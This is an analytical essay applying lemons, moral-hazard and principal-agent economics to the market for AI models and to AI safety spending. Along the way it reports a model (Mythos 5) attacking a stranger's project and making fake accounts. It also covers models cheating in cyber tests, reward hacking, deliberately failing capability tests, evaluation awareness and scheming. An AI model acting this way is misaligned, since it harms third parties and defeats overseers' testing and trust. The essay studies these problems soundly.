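A person who has observed a disposition may still be unable to prove it. Bad dispositions are easier to prove than good ones, since one authentic transcript can show that a model behaved badly, but no number of clean transcripts can show that it never would. Even that one transcript may be hard to share. After the July incident, only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could study the unredacted records, and a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review. Everyone else has to trust these organisations. How well outside auditors can check dispositions on others' behalf depends on their access and independence.

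*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), helps explain why good dispositions are hard to prove. It models an AI agent whose preferences and capabilities are unknown to the person using it. The agent can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot fake one, so only a pass is conclusive. Good preferences can be faked, because an agent with bad ones may still be able to behave well during a test.

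In one of their examples, the best action depends on a circumstance θ that the agent has information about. The human's loss from an action a is (a − θ)², while the agent acts to minimise (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. If more capable agents are less biased, a test of capability also screens for alignment, and the human does as well as if she knew the agent's bias. If more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help, and the best she can do is allow every agent the same fixed set of actions.

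The evidence does not clearly show that models behave better or worse as they become more capable, so a buyer can't infer a model's dispositions from its capability scores. In July 2026, AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, and that across developers the rate did not rise or fall with capability. In the later simulations, the attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, but newer Claude models had lower rates.

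### When the developer does not know either

The classical theory assumes an informed seller, like the mechanic, but an AI developer may not know its own model's dispositions. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as apparently its best-aligned release to date, and in the same list of findings acknowledged errors in its own training, monitoring and evaluation. If a developer sincerely believes that an unsafe model is safe, neither it nor the buyer knows the truth, and the developer's honesty cannot fix that.

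Even when neither the developer nor the buyer knows a model's disposition, the developer knows more than the buyer. It has seen the training and the internal tests, and it decides how much to investigate. The classical asymmetry between seller and buyer therefore still applies to what the developer has found and how hard it has looked.

Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, thinks the difficulty goes deeper than missing information and calls it "asymmetric understanding". When only information is asymmetric, both parties see the world in the same terms and one of them knows more facts. Under asymmetric understanding, one party can anticipate how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong and nobody can translate between them. Brunnermeier's definition is that a person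 understands something if no further correct detail would change the answer to the question at hand by more than a chosen tolerance.

Not knowing how something works is not enough to create an information asymmetry. Aspirin went on sale in 1899 and scientists explained how it worked only in 1971, but the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. Brunnermeier's example of a real asymmetry is the 37th move of a 2016 game of Go, in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and the asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out its logic. The asymmetry lasts only if the AI understands the situation and adapts in ways that prevent people from learning from results.

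Evaluation awareness is the best evidence for asymmetric understanding, in which one party can read the other but not the reverse. Unlike aspirin in a clinical trial, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But Mythos 5 does not fit the definition well. It mistook a real maintainer for a simulated character, and its fake accounts did not persuade him. This seems closer to what Brunnermeier calls mutual non-understanding, in which neither party can read the other. Researchers also learned a good deal about the tendency within three months, and in the set-up Souly describes, the models could not tell a test from real use. Brunnermeier presents asymmetric understanding as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and on present evidence mutual non-understanding describes the market better.

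Brunnermeier also disagrees with Bergemann and colleagues about whether a model has anything to disclose. He argues that an AI agent has no hidden type to elicit, and that its explanations of itself are "cheap talk". Bergemann and colleagues assume that the agent knows its own preferences and capabilities before it reports them, so a well-designed reward can make an honest report worthwhile. The replays of the July incident cast some doubt on this assumption, since Mythos 5 correctly answered that an attack would do harm and then attacked anyway. A defender could reply that a direct question and a long task give the agent different incentives.

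## Akerlof's lemons problem applied to AI models

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed what can happen to a market when sellers know more than buyers, as AI developers usually do. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. When Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in 2001, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

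### How a market can vanish

Akerlof supposes that the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, so all the cars sell at a single price, p.

An owner sells only if the price is at least equal to the car's quality. The cars on offer therefore range from 0 to p, with an average quality of p/2. To a buyer, such a car is worth on average

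3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4

At any price p, buyers will pay less than p, so no trade takes place. If the price starts at 2, every owner is willing to sell, the average quality is 1, and buyers will pay only 1.5. At 1.5, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.75, and buyers will pay only 1.125. The same thing happens at every lower price. If everyone could see each car's quality, and buyers had enough money, all the cars would sell, with an average gain of half a unit per sale.

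In Akerlof's example, buyers know that they can't tell which cars are good, so they offer less, and the owners of good cars keep them. Nobody cheats anyone, although students often take the example for a story about dealers who cheat trusting customers, as Econlib (2013) points out.

Insurers already called this problem adverse selection. The hidden trait is fixed before the contract, so the price affects who takes part. Akerlof uses adverse selection to explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance. As the premium rose, healthier people dropped out, and those who remained were more expensive to insure.

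The total collapse depends on the numbers chosen. If buyers valued the cars at twice their quality or more, they would pay the asking price and every car would sell. Trade would also survive if the worst cars had a quality of 1 instead of 0. At a price of 2, all owners would sell, the average quality would be 1.5, and buyers would pay up to 2.25. This suggests that banning only the worst AI models could preserve trade in the best ones, even if buyers still could not tell the remaining models apart.

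### Sound and unsound models at one price

The same reasoning applies to two kinds of AI model, illustrated here with invented figures. A sound model has the dispositions its buyers want. It costs $8 a month to supply to each customer, who values it at $12. An unsound model behaves just as well in ordinary use but badly under pressure. It costs $4 to supply and is worth only $5 because of the harm it may do. Each month, the sound model creates a gain of $4 per customer and the unsound one $1.

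Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay no more than the average value. If a share s of the models is sound, the average is

12s + 5(1 − s) = 5 + 7s

Suppliers of sound models cover their costs only if this is at least $8, which requires s to be at least 3/7, or about 43%.

| Share of sound models | Price | Profit on a sound model | Profit on an unsound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $9.20 | $1.20 | $5.20 |
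| 50% | $8.50 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| 40% | $7.80 | −$0.20 | $3.80 |
| 0% | $5.00 | – | $1.00 |

At 40%, the suppliers of sound models lose money and leave, and the price drops to $5. The other suppliers' profit also falls, from $3.80 to $1 per customer, because they had been charging for a reputation that came from the sound models. Akerlof argues more generally that when buyers judge by an average, the rewards for good quality go mainly to the whole group rather than to the seller who provides it.

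This kind of loss would be hard to notice. When good used cars leave the market, there are fewer cars to buy, but software is easy to copy, so the remaining suppliers could serve everyone. If 40 of 100 customers use sound models, the gains from trade are $220 a month. If all 100 use unsound models, the gains fall to $100, although every customer still has a model.

The threshold for any set of figures is

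s ≥ (cost of sound − value of unsound) / (value of sound − value of unsound)

If a sound model cost only $5 to supply, the threshold would be zero and unsound models could never drive it out. If an unsound model left a customer $20 worse off, sound models would need to make up 7/8 of the market to stay in it. If they left, customers would buy nothing, as in Akerlof's car market.

### What soundness costs, and whether sellers leave

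An economics blog post, *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), applies Akerlof's argument to AI safety and concludes that firms with safe models will start to drop out of the market, but it says only that safety "presumably" costs more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers some support, since it describes competition as sharpening the trade-off between speed and safety. The extra cost probably varies widely between dispositions. One added sentence stopped the cheating in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, while Anthropic's search for security incidents covered 481 million transcripts.

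A developer pays once for much of the work of making a model sound, because that work happens during training. Serving a sound model need not cost more than serving an unsound one, although some safeguards, such as monitoring, add to the cost of every request. A developer that has already trained a sound model will therefore keep selling it at prices too low to have justified the training.

In Akerlof's used-car market, the owner of a good car can refuse a low price and keep driving the car. A developer that withdraws a trained model saves the running costs and may still use the model internally, but it gives up all sales of that model. Adverse selection among AI models would therefore probably appear in the next generation, when a developer that could not recover the cost of careful training spends less on it. Because this is a choice about effort as much as a form of exit, it also involves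 moral hazard, the other main problem of hidden information.

Buyers who bear the cost of failures may pay more for a sound product. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on an AI model pay for safety problems themselves, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, but only if those firms can tell that the model is safer.

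### When the seller knows no more than the buyer

The blog post also assumes that AI firms know whether their own models are good, which the Mythos 5 incident showed to be only partly true. Akerlof found that when buyers and sellers have the same estimate of each car's quality, trade goes on as if everyone were informed. If nobody can tell one car from another, an owner values any car at the average quality, 1, and a buyer values it at 1.5, so every car sells at some price in between.

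Kartik and Zhong (2026), in *Lemonade from lemons*, study a more general market in which a seller names a price and a buyer accepts or refuses. They find that all the gains from trade are realised when both sides know everything, and also when neither side knows anything. Their main analysis assumes that the item is never worth less to the buyer than it costs the seller. Some AI models may not meet that condition because they do more damage than they are worth, in which case steady trade between two uninformed parties would not show that the trade is beneficial.

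Shared ignorance also removes the reward for improvement. Suppose every developer spends $6 per customer, and 30% of developers end up with a sound model without knowing it. With the values used above, buyers pay $7.10 and every developer earns $1.10 per customer. One developer then finds that spending another dollar per customer would raise its chance of a sound model from 30% to 60%. The improvement would be worth $2.10 to the average customer, but customers cannot see it and would still pay $7.10, so the developer would lose the extra dollar.

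A developer that does not know its model's quality must decide whether to investigate before selling it. *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It* (Pavan and Tirole, 2025) models sellers who choose how much to learn before they offer an item for sale. When the gains from trade are large, an uninformed seller will sell, while one who has investigated may keep the item if it turns out to be good. Buyers who expect sellers to investigate therefore offer less. At a lower price, a seller loses more by unknowingly selling a good item, and so has more reason to investigate.

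A market can therefore tip from little scrutiny by sellers and frequent trade to heavy scrutiny and little trade. Sellers are worse off under heavy scrutiny even if investigating costs them nothing, and Pavan and Tirole find that a seller gains by seeming too busy or too unskilled to investigate. In Akerlof's car example, buyers will pay up to 1.5 for a car if they think its owner doesn't know its quality, and nothing if they think the owner does.

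Developers test their models and publish some results, which seems to contradict this. One reason they do so is that a developer can repair a fault it discovers, whereas the seller in Pavan and Tirole's theory can only decide whether to sell. Another is that buyers learn something about the model from a published result, while proof that the seller has investigated shows them only that the seller knows more than they do. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study an uninformed seller who can pay for a test and choose whether to disclose the result. They expect simple pass/fail certificates to dominate when sellers choose the test, and they find that a higher standard for passing could make the market more efficient.

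Most developers probably know some but not all of their models' dispositions. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, showed that trade may rise or fall as sellers learn more. Better-informed sellers make buyers more suspicious, which lowers demand, but what the sellers learn can also change how much they offer for sale. Better information for buyers is a safer remedy because it increases trade whenever demand falls as the price rises.

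### What buyers believe about the average

In Akerlof's model, buyers cannot judge the quality of an individual car, but they know the average quality of the cars on sale. This is plausible for cars because every owner learns within months whether a car is a lemon, and owners tell other people. Nobody knows the average quality of AI models in this way, because the owner of an unsound model may never learn that it is unsound.

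Buyers' wrong beliefs about how many models are sound can hurt either sellers or buyers. Suppose that 60% of models are sound but buyers think that only 40% are. Buyers offer $7.80, and sound models leave the market, though they could have stayed if buyers had known the true share. If 30% are sound and buyers believe that 60% are, they pay $9.20 for models worth $7.10 on average. Sound models then stay only because customers overpay, and sellers of unsound models earn $5.20 per customer. This market would fit the students' mistaken reading of Akerlof, in which sellers profit from unsuspecting buyers.

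*Buyer Information and Adverse Selection* finds that informed buyers can crowd others out of the market for high-quality goods, leaving the uninformed with a worse selection. This is a serious problem with cars, because a good car bought by an expert is no longer available to other buyers. It matters less for AI, because a bank and a florist can use the same sound model. The florist would lose out only if the developer reserved that model for customers able to check it.

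AI buyers also choose among a handful of developers that sell under their own names at different prices, rather than among many anonymous sellers. They can therefore estimate the quality of each developer's models separately. Akerlof includes brand names among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem because a disappointed customer can stop buying the brand, but this works only if the customer notices the poor quality.

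### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei and colleagues tested how people behave in a market that contains AI lemons. They recruited 330 participants online and gave each 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems at no charge. A correct answer earned 30 coins and a wrong one earned nothing. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people would get about 55% of the answers right.

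A good system was right 90% of the time. The paper's payoff calculations put a lemon's accuracy at 15%, but another passage gives 15% as its error rate. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was correct, but the researchers replaced all ten systems each time, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score of roughly 65% or 90%. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the lemons, just as a model can do well on benchmarks and badly in real use. Combining these two conditions with three, six or nine lemons made six groups of 50 people. Another 30 people faced nine lemons and saw both the accuracy score and a rating of the data behind each system, which together identified the one good system.

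The next table gives the chance that a randomly chosen system would be right, first for the whole pool and then for the high-scoring systems. Both figures follow from the design. The last two columns show how often people delegated, with the two disclosure groups combined, and how many more coins they earned per set of ten decisions when they could see the scores.

| Lemons in the pool | Right, any system | Right, high score only | Decisions delegated | Extra coins from scores |
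|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 (not significant) |

People delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted too little. Someone who expects to get 55% right should delegate every decision when there are three lemons. With nine, they should delegate none, even if they see the scores. Erlei and colleagues asked participants to guess the number of lemons. The guesses were too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and they hardly improved over time. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the groups that saw scores were told the true number. If they were, slow learning is a less plausible explanation for their choices.

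In Akerlof's model, suspicious buyers withdraw when lemons are common, but people in this study still handed over a third of their decisions when nine in ten systems were bad. If buyers of real AI models behave the same way, the market is unlikely to collapse completely, and bad suppliers will keep more of their customers than the theory predicts.

The accuracy scores did not make people delegate more often, but they helped them choose better systems. The odds of choosing a lemon fell by about 91% with three lemons in the pool, 60% with six and 55% with nine. The scores also offset most of the loss from doubling the lemons from three to six. Without scores, the doubling cost people about 39 coins in every ten decisions. With scores, people facing six lemons were still about 14 coins behind people facing three without scores. These estimates are a little less favourable than Erlei and colleagues'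 conclusion that the scores were strong enough to offset the doubling.

People who could identify the good system with certainty delegated only 58% of their decisions, although it was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 coins less than they would have by always delegating, a loss of nearly a fifth. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but did not test them. Even a supplier that could prove its product was good would have missed many sales.

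The experiment had no real sellers to set prices, choose what quality to offer or leave the market, so it tests only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument. Its labels were also truthful, cost nothing to produce and had a known error rate.

In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, the hidden quality was accuracy, and participants saw the result of every choice within seconds. They misjudged the pool of systems despite 30 rounds of this feedback, and buyers get much less feedback about a model's dispositions. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that safety and fairness are harder to measure and explain, and that users might underestimate such risks even with full disclosure. A closer test of dispositions would use systems that perform equally well for 29 rounds and differ only in the last.

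## Adverse selection and moral hazard in AI safety

Buyers of AI face moral hazard as well as adverse selection. In Akerlof's market a fixed trait, or type, is hidden, while in moral hazard an action is hidden, such as how much care a developer puts into its next model. Both terms come from insurance. For example, moral hazard occurs when a shopkeeper stops checking the wiring once the shop has fire insurance.

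Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, thought the insurance terms "adverse selection" and "moral hazard" fitted only special cases and preferred "hidden information" and "hidden action". He called the person who acts the agent, and the person whose welfare depends on the action the principal. For example, a doctor is the agent and the patient is the principal. The two need not have a contract. Arrow counted a careless driver as the agent of the person the car hits, though he admitted this was an odd use of language. In the same sense, an AI developer is the agent of a hospital that criminals attack using the developer's model, even though the hospital never bought anything from the developer.

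### Three ways to tell them apart

One test for telling adverse selection from moral hazard is whether the hidden thing was fixed before the contract. In the employment example in Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (2005), the problem is adverse selection if the worker knows his own ability from the start and the employer does not, and moral hazard if the employer knows the worker's ability but not how hard he works.

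Another test is whether changing the payment would change what is hidden. A bonus can make a worker try harder, but it can't change the talent he arrived with, only who applies for the job.

The remaining test is whether screening or monitoring solves the problem. Screening means finding out the type, for example with a skills test at the interview, and monitoring means watching the work.

These tests can give different answers. Rasmusen describes a mixed case in which neither side knows the worker's ability at first and the worker learns it on the job. He classifies this as moral hazard, but acknowledges that some economists would call it adverse selection.

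### Four things an AI buyer cannot see

The dispositions of a finished model meet every criterion for adverse selection. When a firm buys a coding agent, training is already over, and paying twice as much per token will not change how the agent handles a faulty software test. The firm can screen the agent by planting such a test, but it would learn little about the agent by watching the developer's engineers. This assumes that the provider keeps serving the same model, since secretly substituting a cheaper one would be a hidden action.

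The tests give different answers about whether a developer's spending on safety work is a problem of adverse selection or moral hazard. A firm that buys today faces adverse selection, because the spending is already as fixed as the model. But the developer chose the amount based partly on what buyers would pay, and it will choose again for its next model, so the market as a whole faces moral hazard. Monitoring helps if someone does it while the safety work is going on.

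Suppose that two days before a launch, a developer's staff find that the new model sometimes deletes records when a database responds slowly, and the company releases it anyway. Buyers can see the release but don't know about the finding, so they cannot judge whether the release was right. Arrow describes this situation, in which the principal may observe the action "but does not know whether it is the most appropriate one". Because the launch brings in revenue, payment can affect the decision to release, though not the finding itself. The natural remedy is to disclose the finding.

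A model does its work after the contract is made, and the buyer usually sees the final report rather than every step. This timing makes the problem one of moral hazard, but a model earns nothing from its work, so payment can influence its conduct only through the developer. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, point out that many providers charge by the token, so a model trained to maximise its developer's profit would have an incentive to write needlessly long answers. In their economic model, the value of a job depends on the agent's type, its effort and luck. The client sees only the result, and so can't tell whether a poor one is due to a bad agent, low effort or bad luck.

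| What the buyer cannot see | Fixed before the contract? | Would payment change it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions of a finished model | Yes | No | Screening |
| Developer's spending on safety work | Yes for this model, no for the next | Yes | Monitoring during the work |
| Release despite a worrying finding | Yes for new customers, no for existing subscribers | The finding no, the decision yes | Disclosure |
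| The model's conduct on a task | No | Only through the developer | Monitoring |

In the last row, the buyer depends on the developer, and both depend on the model. The developer is the buyer's agent, but it is also a principal whose own agent, the model, may behave in ways the developer did not intend.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of developers take care, and that careful training produces a sound model 90% of the time and careless training 50% of the time. Then 82% of models are sound. Perfect incentives would make every developer careful, but would raise that share only to 90%. The other 10% of models would be unsound even though their developers had done everything buyers could have asked.

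### When a developer will spend on hidden safety

Let c be the cost of some safety work that buyers cannot see, q the chance that skipping it leads to a failure that becomes public, and L what the developer would then lose in customers, damages and reputation. A developer that cares only about money does the work only if

q × L ≥ c

Suppose the work costs $20 million and an exposed failure would cost the developer $500 million. If the chance of exposure is 3%, the expected loss is $15 million, so the developer skips the work. It would do the work if the chance were at least 4%. This calculation leaves out harm to customers. Even if skipping the work exposed them to $100 million in expected damage, and they were willing to pay the $20 million between them, they could not check that the developer had spent it on safety.

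Careful developers have public failures too, which weakens the incentive to take care. If the work only reduces the chance of a public failure from 5% to 2%, it saves the developer an average of 3% of $500 million, again $15 million. If investigators could establish who had taken care, and customers forgave those developers, the work would save the full 5%, or $25 million, and the developer would do it.

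Insurance can weaken the incentive further. If an insurer covers 80% of the loss, L falls to $100 million and the chance of exposure would have to reach 20%. Insurers could restore the incentive by inspecting clients and charging careless ones more, but their record at this is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance for the most advanced AI, notes that it is easy to find cases in which insurers failed to curb moral hazard or helped policyholders avoid liability.

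Holmstrom (1979) notes that moral hazard need not cause an efficiency loss when the agent is risk-neutral, because the agent can agree to bear the full result of its actions. A developer cannot always do so, because it can lose no more than it is worth and some victims never learn which model harmed them.

The condition also leaves out conscience. Arrow thought the relation between doctor and patient fit the theory almost perfectly, yet doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. He attributed much of their diligence to reputation and to professional ethics learned in training. AI engineers may have similar scruples, but they have no equivalent of a medical licence to lose, and their employer may overrule them.

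### Rewarding what buyers can measure

In practice, a developer divides its staff and computing power between several tasks, not the single one assumed so far, and buyers can measure some of them much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this problem with teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Such pay makes teachers work harder on the basic skills in the tests, but draws their time away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the test answers.

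The best reward for the measured task depends on what it does to the unmeasured one. If the measurement is exact, their formula reduces to

reward = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and k is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose an hour of capability work is worth $10 to buyers and an hour of disposition work is worth $8. If each extra hour on capability displaces half an hour on dispositions, the best reward for capability work is $6 an hour rather than $10. If disposition work is worth $24 an hour, the best reward is minus $2, so buyers would do better to discourage capability work. If the agent dislikes risk, noise in the measure moves the best reward closer to zero.

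Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that paying a fixed wage with no bonus can be best when the unmeasured task is essential, time spent on one task is lost to the other, and the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

AI buyers can compare models by their scores on coding or science tests, but they learn little about the models' dispositions. The theory therefore predicts that developers will put too much effort into raising the scores. An employer with this problem could cut the bonus for measured work, but in the AI market the reward for capability comes from many buyers who each choose the model that scores better, and none of them could weaken it alone.

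Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same idea to the model itself. They divide the quality of its work into several dimensions, only some of which its evaluators check. The model behaves as though it had a limited budget of effort and weighted each dimension partly by the human's priorities and partly by the evaluators'. Unchecked dimensions get only the human's part of the weight. Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions receive no more effort than the human would want, and normally less. For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluators check one, and the model puts half its weight on their scores. If returns to effort follow a square root, the model spends 80% of its effort on the checked dimension instead of 50%.

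Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. Counting each tool and each pair, there are 55 things to check with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. A team that runs five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This overstates the difficulty of testing dispositions, since an agent that reports honestly when it uses a database will probably also do so when it sends email, and testers can learn a lot from a sample. Wang and Huang proposed an experiment on the effect of adding tools but did not run it.

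However, work on one task may help the other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual definitions, under which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula covers both. If each extra hour on capability also brings half an extra hour of useful work on dispositions, k is −½ and the best reward rises to $14. Buyers who chase high scores would then be helping to improve dispositions. Wang and Huang accept that unchecked qualities can benefit in this way, but add that some neglect remains unless each one is closely tied to something that evaluators check.

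Whether work on one of the two tasks helps with the other probably varies between dispositions. An agent that misreads instructions is both less useful and less safe, so work on that fault improves usefulness and safety together. Refusing to help with a cyberattack is different, because the skill that lets a model find security holes for a system's owners also makes it useful to thieves. The UK institute found that cheating in cyber tests neither rose nor fell with capability across developers, which is evidence neither that the tasks help each other nor that they conflict.

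Holmstrom and Milgrom offer some evidence for their theory from fast food. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, pay the chain at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They argue that a franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell because he also loses if he neglects the restaurant's long-term value. An AI developer similarly owns its brand, but this gives it a reason to look after its models' hidden dispositions only to the extent that the brand's value depends on them.

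### Working with an AI of unknown alignment

Economists have recently begun to study the second layer directly, with the AI as the agent. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang 2025) asks how much information to give an AI that may be misaligned. It assumes the AI is either fully aligned with its user or fully opposed, and knows the truth in either case. The AI can report anything consistent with the user's existing records.

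Suppose 40 of 100 patients need a risky treatment. Doctors gain a point for each patient they treat correctly and lose a point for each they treat needlessly. They show the AI a new attribute, such as a pattern in the heartbeat, that 40 patients have and 60 lack. In the best case, the 40 are exactly those who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the doctors gain 40 points. But a hostile AI could report that none of the 40 need treatment and that two-thirds of the 60 do. That still adds up to 40 patients, so the lie matches the records. The doctors then treat all 60, none of whom need it.

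The doctors can limit the damage by showing the AI an attribute that singles out fewer patients.

| Patients the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +40 | −60 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20 | +20 | −20 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The weight on the worst case can be read as the probability that the AI is hostile. Giving the AI partial information is useful only when the need for treatment is fairly balanced. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when fewer than a third of patients in every group need treatment, or more than two-thirds do, the doctors should give the AI full information if the probability that it is hostile is below one half, and shut it out if the probability is above one half.

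This is adverse selection without screening, since the user never learns the AI's type and only limits what a bad one can do. The result depends heavily on the records. If 30 of 100 patients need treatment, a hostile AI could cause at most 30 needless treatments with the records and 70 without them. Buyers of credence goods often lack such records, because nobody ever finds out which treatments patients needed. The assumption of total hostility is also extreme. Mythos 5 was working on the exercise it had been given when it attacked a stranger's project in July 2026.

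Bergemann and colleagues allow the user to screen, and they combine hidden type with hidden action. Their agent reports its type, for example through its test results, and then chooses what to do. They prove that a designer needs to consider only schemes in which the agent reports honestly and then follows the recommendation it receives, because more complicated schemes can't achieve any other outcomes. The scheme must also deter the agent from lying about its type and then disobeying.

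Their framework explains why tests fail when more capable models are more biased. In one example, the designer sets a cap on an AI's actions, such as a spending limit, and a model's bias is 0.4 times its capability minus 0.1. If she knew each model's capability, she would set a cap of 0.78 for a model of capability 0.8 and a tighter cap of 0.70 for a more biased model of capability 1. But if she had to rely on tests to assign these caps, the stronger model could get the looser cap by deliberately failing the harder test. To prevent this, she has to give both models the same cap.

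Bergemann and colleagues also show that knowing a model's bias is valuable in itself. If an AI is free to act, the expected loss is the square of its average bias plus the variance of that bias. Suppose one model has no bias with 90% probability and a bias of 1 otherwise. Its average bias is 0.1, so its expected loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A second model is known to have a bias of 0.3, so its loss is 0.09. A buyer should slightly prefer the second model, even though its average bias is three times as large, and can reduce the loss further by setting a suitable cap.

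Training rewards for an AI need not cost money, so a designer has more freedom in setting them than an employer has in setting pay. Bergemann and colleagues show that when agents have different beliefs about one another, the designer could in theory get any outcome she wanted by rewarding them for accurate reports about each other. This assumes that models respond consistently to rewards. The researchers defend that assumption by predicting, not showing, that commercial pressure will make models more coherent.

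Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, extend the approach to systems in which one AI delegates work to others. They argue, without a formal proof, that the supervising AI faces the same difficulties as a human employer. It cannot hold everything its sub-agents have read, cannot interpret their internal calculations, and may not see their reasoning. If their goals also differ from its own, it has a principal-agent problem.

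They then divide scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, into moral hazard, where a model misbehaves now and conceals it, and adverse selection, where a model behaves well to win trust and use it later. For this, they treat the model's public release as the contract. The division is less clean than they suggest, because a model that waits for an opportunity to misbehave has a hidden type before release and takes hidden actions afterwards.

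### Which remedy suits which problem

Akerlof shared his Nobel prize with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research, Spence studied what informed people can do about adverse selection, and Stiglitz studied what uninformed people can do. Both approaches apply to a finished model's dispositions. A developer can send what Rasmusen calls a signal, which must be a costly action rather than a mere statement. Letting outsiders test a model and publish whatever they find would be a signal, since it hurts a developer more if the model is bad. This signal works less well if the developer does not know what the testers will find. Buyers can screen models by testing them under unusual conditions. If they learn too little, they can follow Fudenberg and Liang and restrict what the model can affect.

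Testing the finished product does much less to encourage safety spending, because it comes too late and a good result may be luck. Inspections during training and liability for harm are better suited, because they raise the chance that a developer is caught neglecting safety or the loss it then suffers. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that limits on competing activities can serve the same purpose as a bonus. A minimum period of safety work before each release would be such a limit, because a developer could not shorten it to launch sooner. Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which supports having a separate safety team. But capability and dispositions come out of the same training, so the separation can never be complete.

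To learn of a developer's worrying findings, buyers need a rule requiring disclosure, outside evaluators with access to internal results, or protection for employees who speak up. To oversee a model's work on a task, they need records of what it did, someone to check them, and permissions no wider than the job requires. Paying the developer more would not help them learn of a finding it has already decided to withhold.

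Screening can also create moral hazard. Once a test of dispositions is public and buyers use it to choose models, developers have reason to train for the test rather than for the disposition. For example, a model could learn to report faulty programming tests without becoming more honest about anything else. Testers can reduce this risk by changing the test conditions often and keeping some of them secret, but buyers then have to trust the testers' results.

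## The basic credence-goods model: undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Screening, monitoring and disclosure all require someone to examine the seller's product, work or records. Prices can sometimes make this unnecessary. In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer published a model of markets in which the same expert, such as a mechanic, diagnoses a problem and sells the solution. Under certain conditions, the mechanic posts prices that remove any reason to cheat, and customers can see this from the price list. When the conditions fail, the market can collapse as completely as Akerlof's used-car market.

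Several earlier models of expert fraud had results that seemed to contradict one another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reproduced most of these results by dropping the assumptions of their own model one or two at a time, and much of the later research starts from that model.

### Two problems, two repairs

A car breaks down because of either a small problem, such as a lack of oil, or a serious one that calls for a new engine. The driver knows only how likely each problem is, but the mechanic always diagnoses the problem correctly. The mechanic then does either a cheap repair, which fixes only the small problem, or an expensive one, which fixes either.

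| | Small problem | Serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap repair | Car runs | Car still broken |
| Expensive repair | Car runs | Car runs |

The driver ends up with a working car in three of the four cases and cannot tell from that alone which of the three it was. The driver learns which repair the car needed only if it still does not run.

For their 2011 experiment, Dulleck and colleagues assigned numbers to the model. A working car is worth 10 points to the driver. Half of all problems are serious. The cheap repair costs the mechanic 2 points and the expensive one costs 6. The driver and the mechanic each get 1.6 points if they do not trade. Prices must be whole numbers from 1 to 11, and the diagnosis is free.

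Giving every car the right repair costs 4 points on average and so creates 6 points of value per car. Giving every car the cheap repair creates 3 points, because only half the cars then run. Giving every car the expensive repair creates 4 points. If a driver and a mechanic don't trade, they have 3.2 points between them, so trading with the right repair makes them 2.8 points better off together.

### Three frauds and four assumptions

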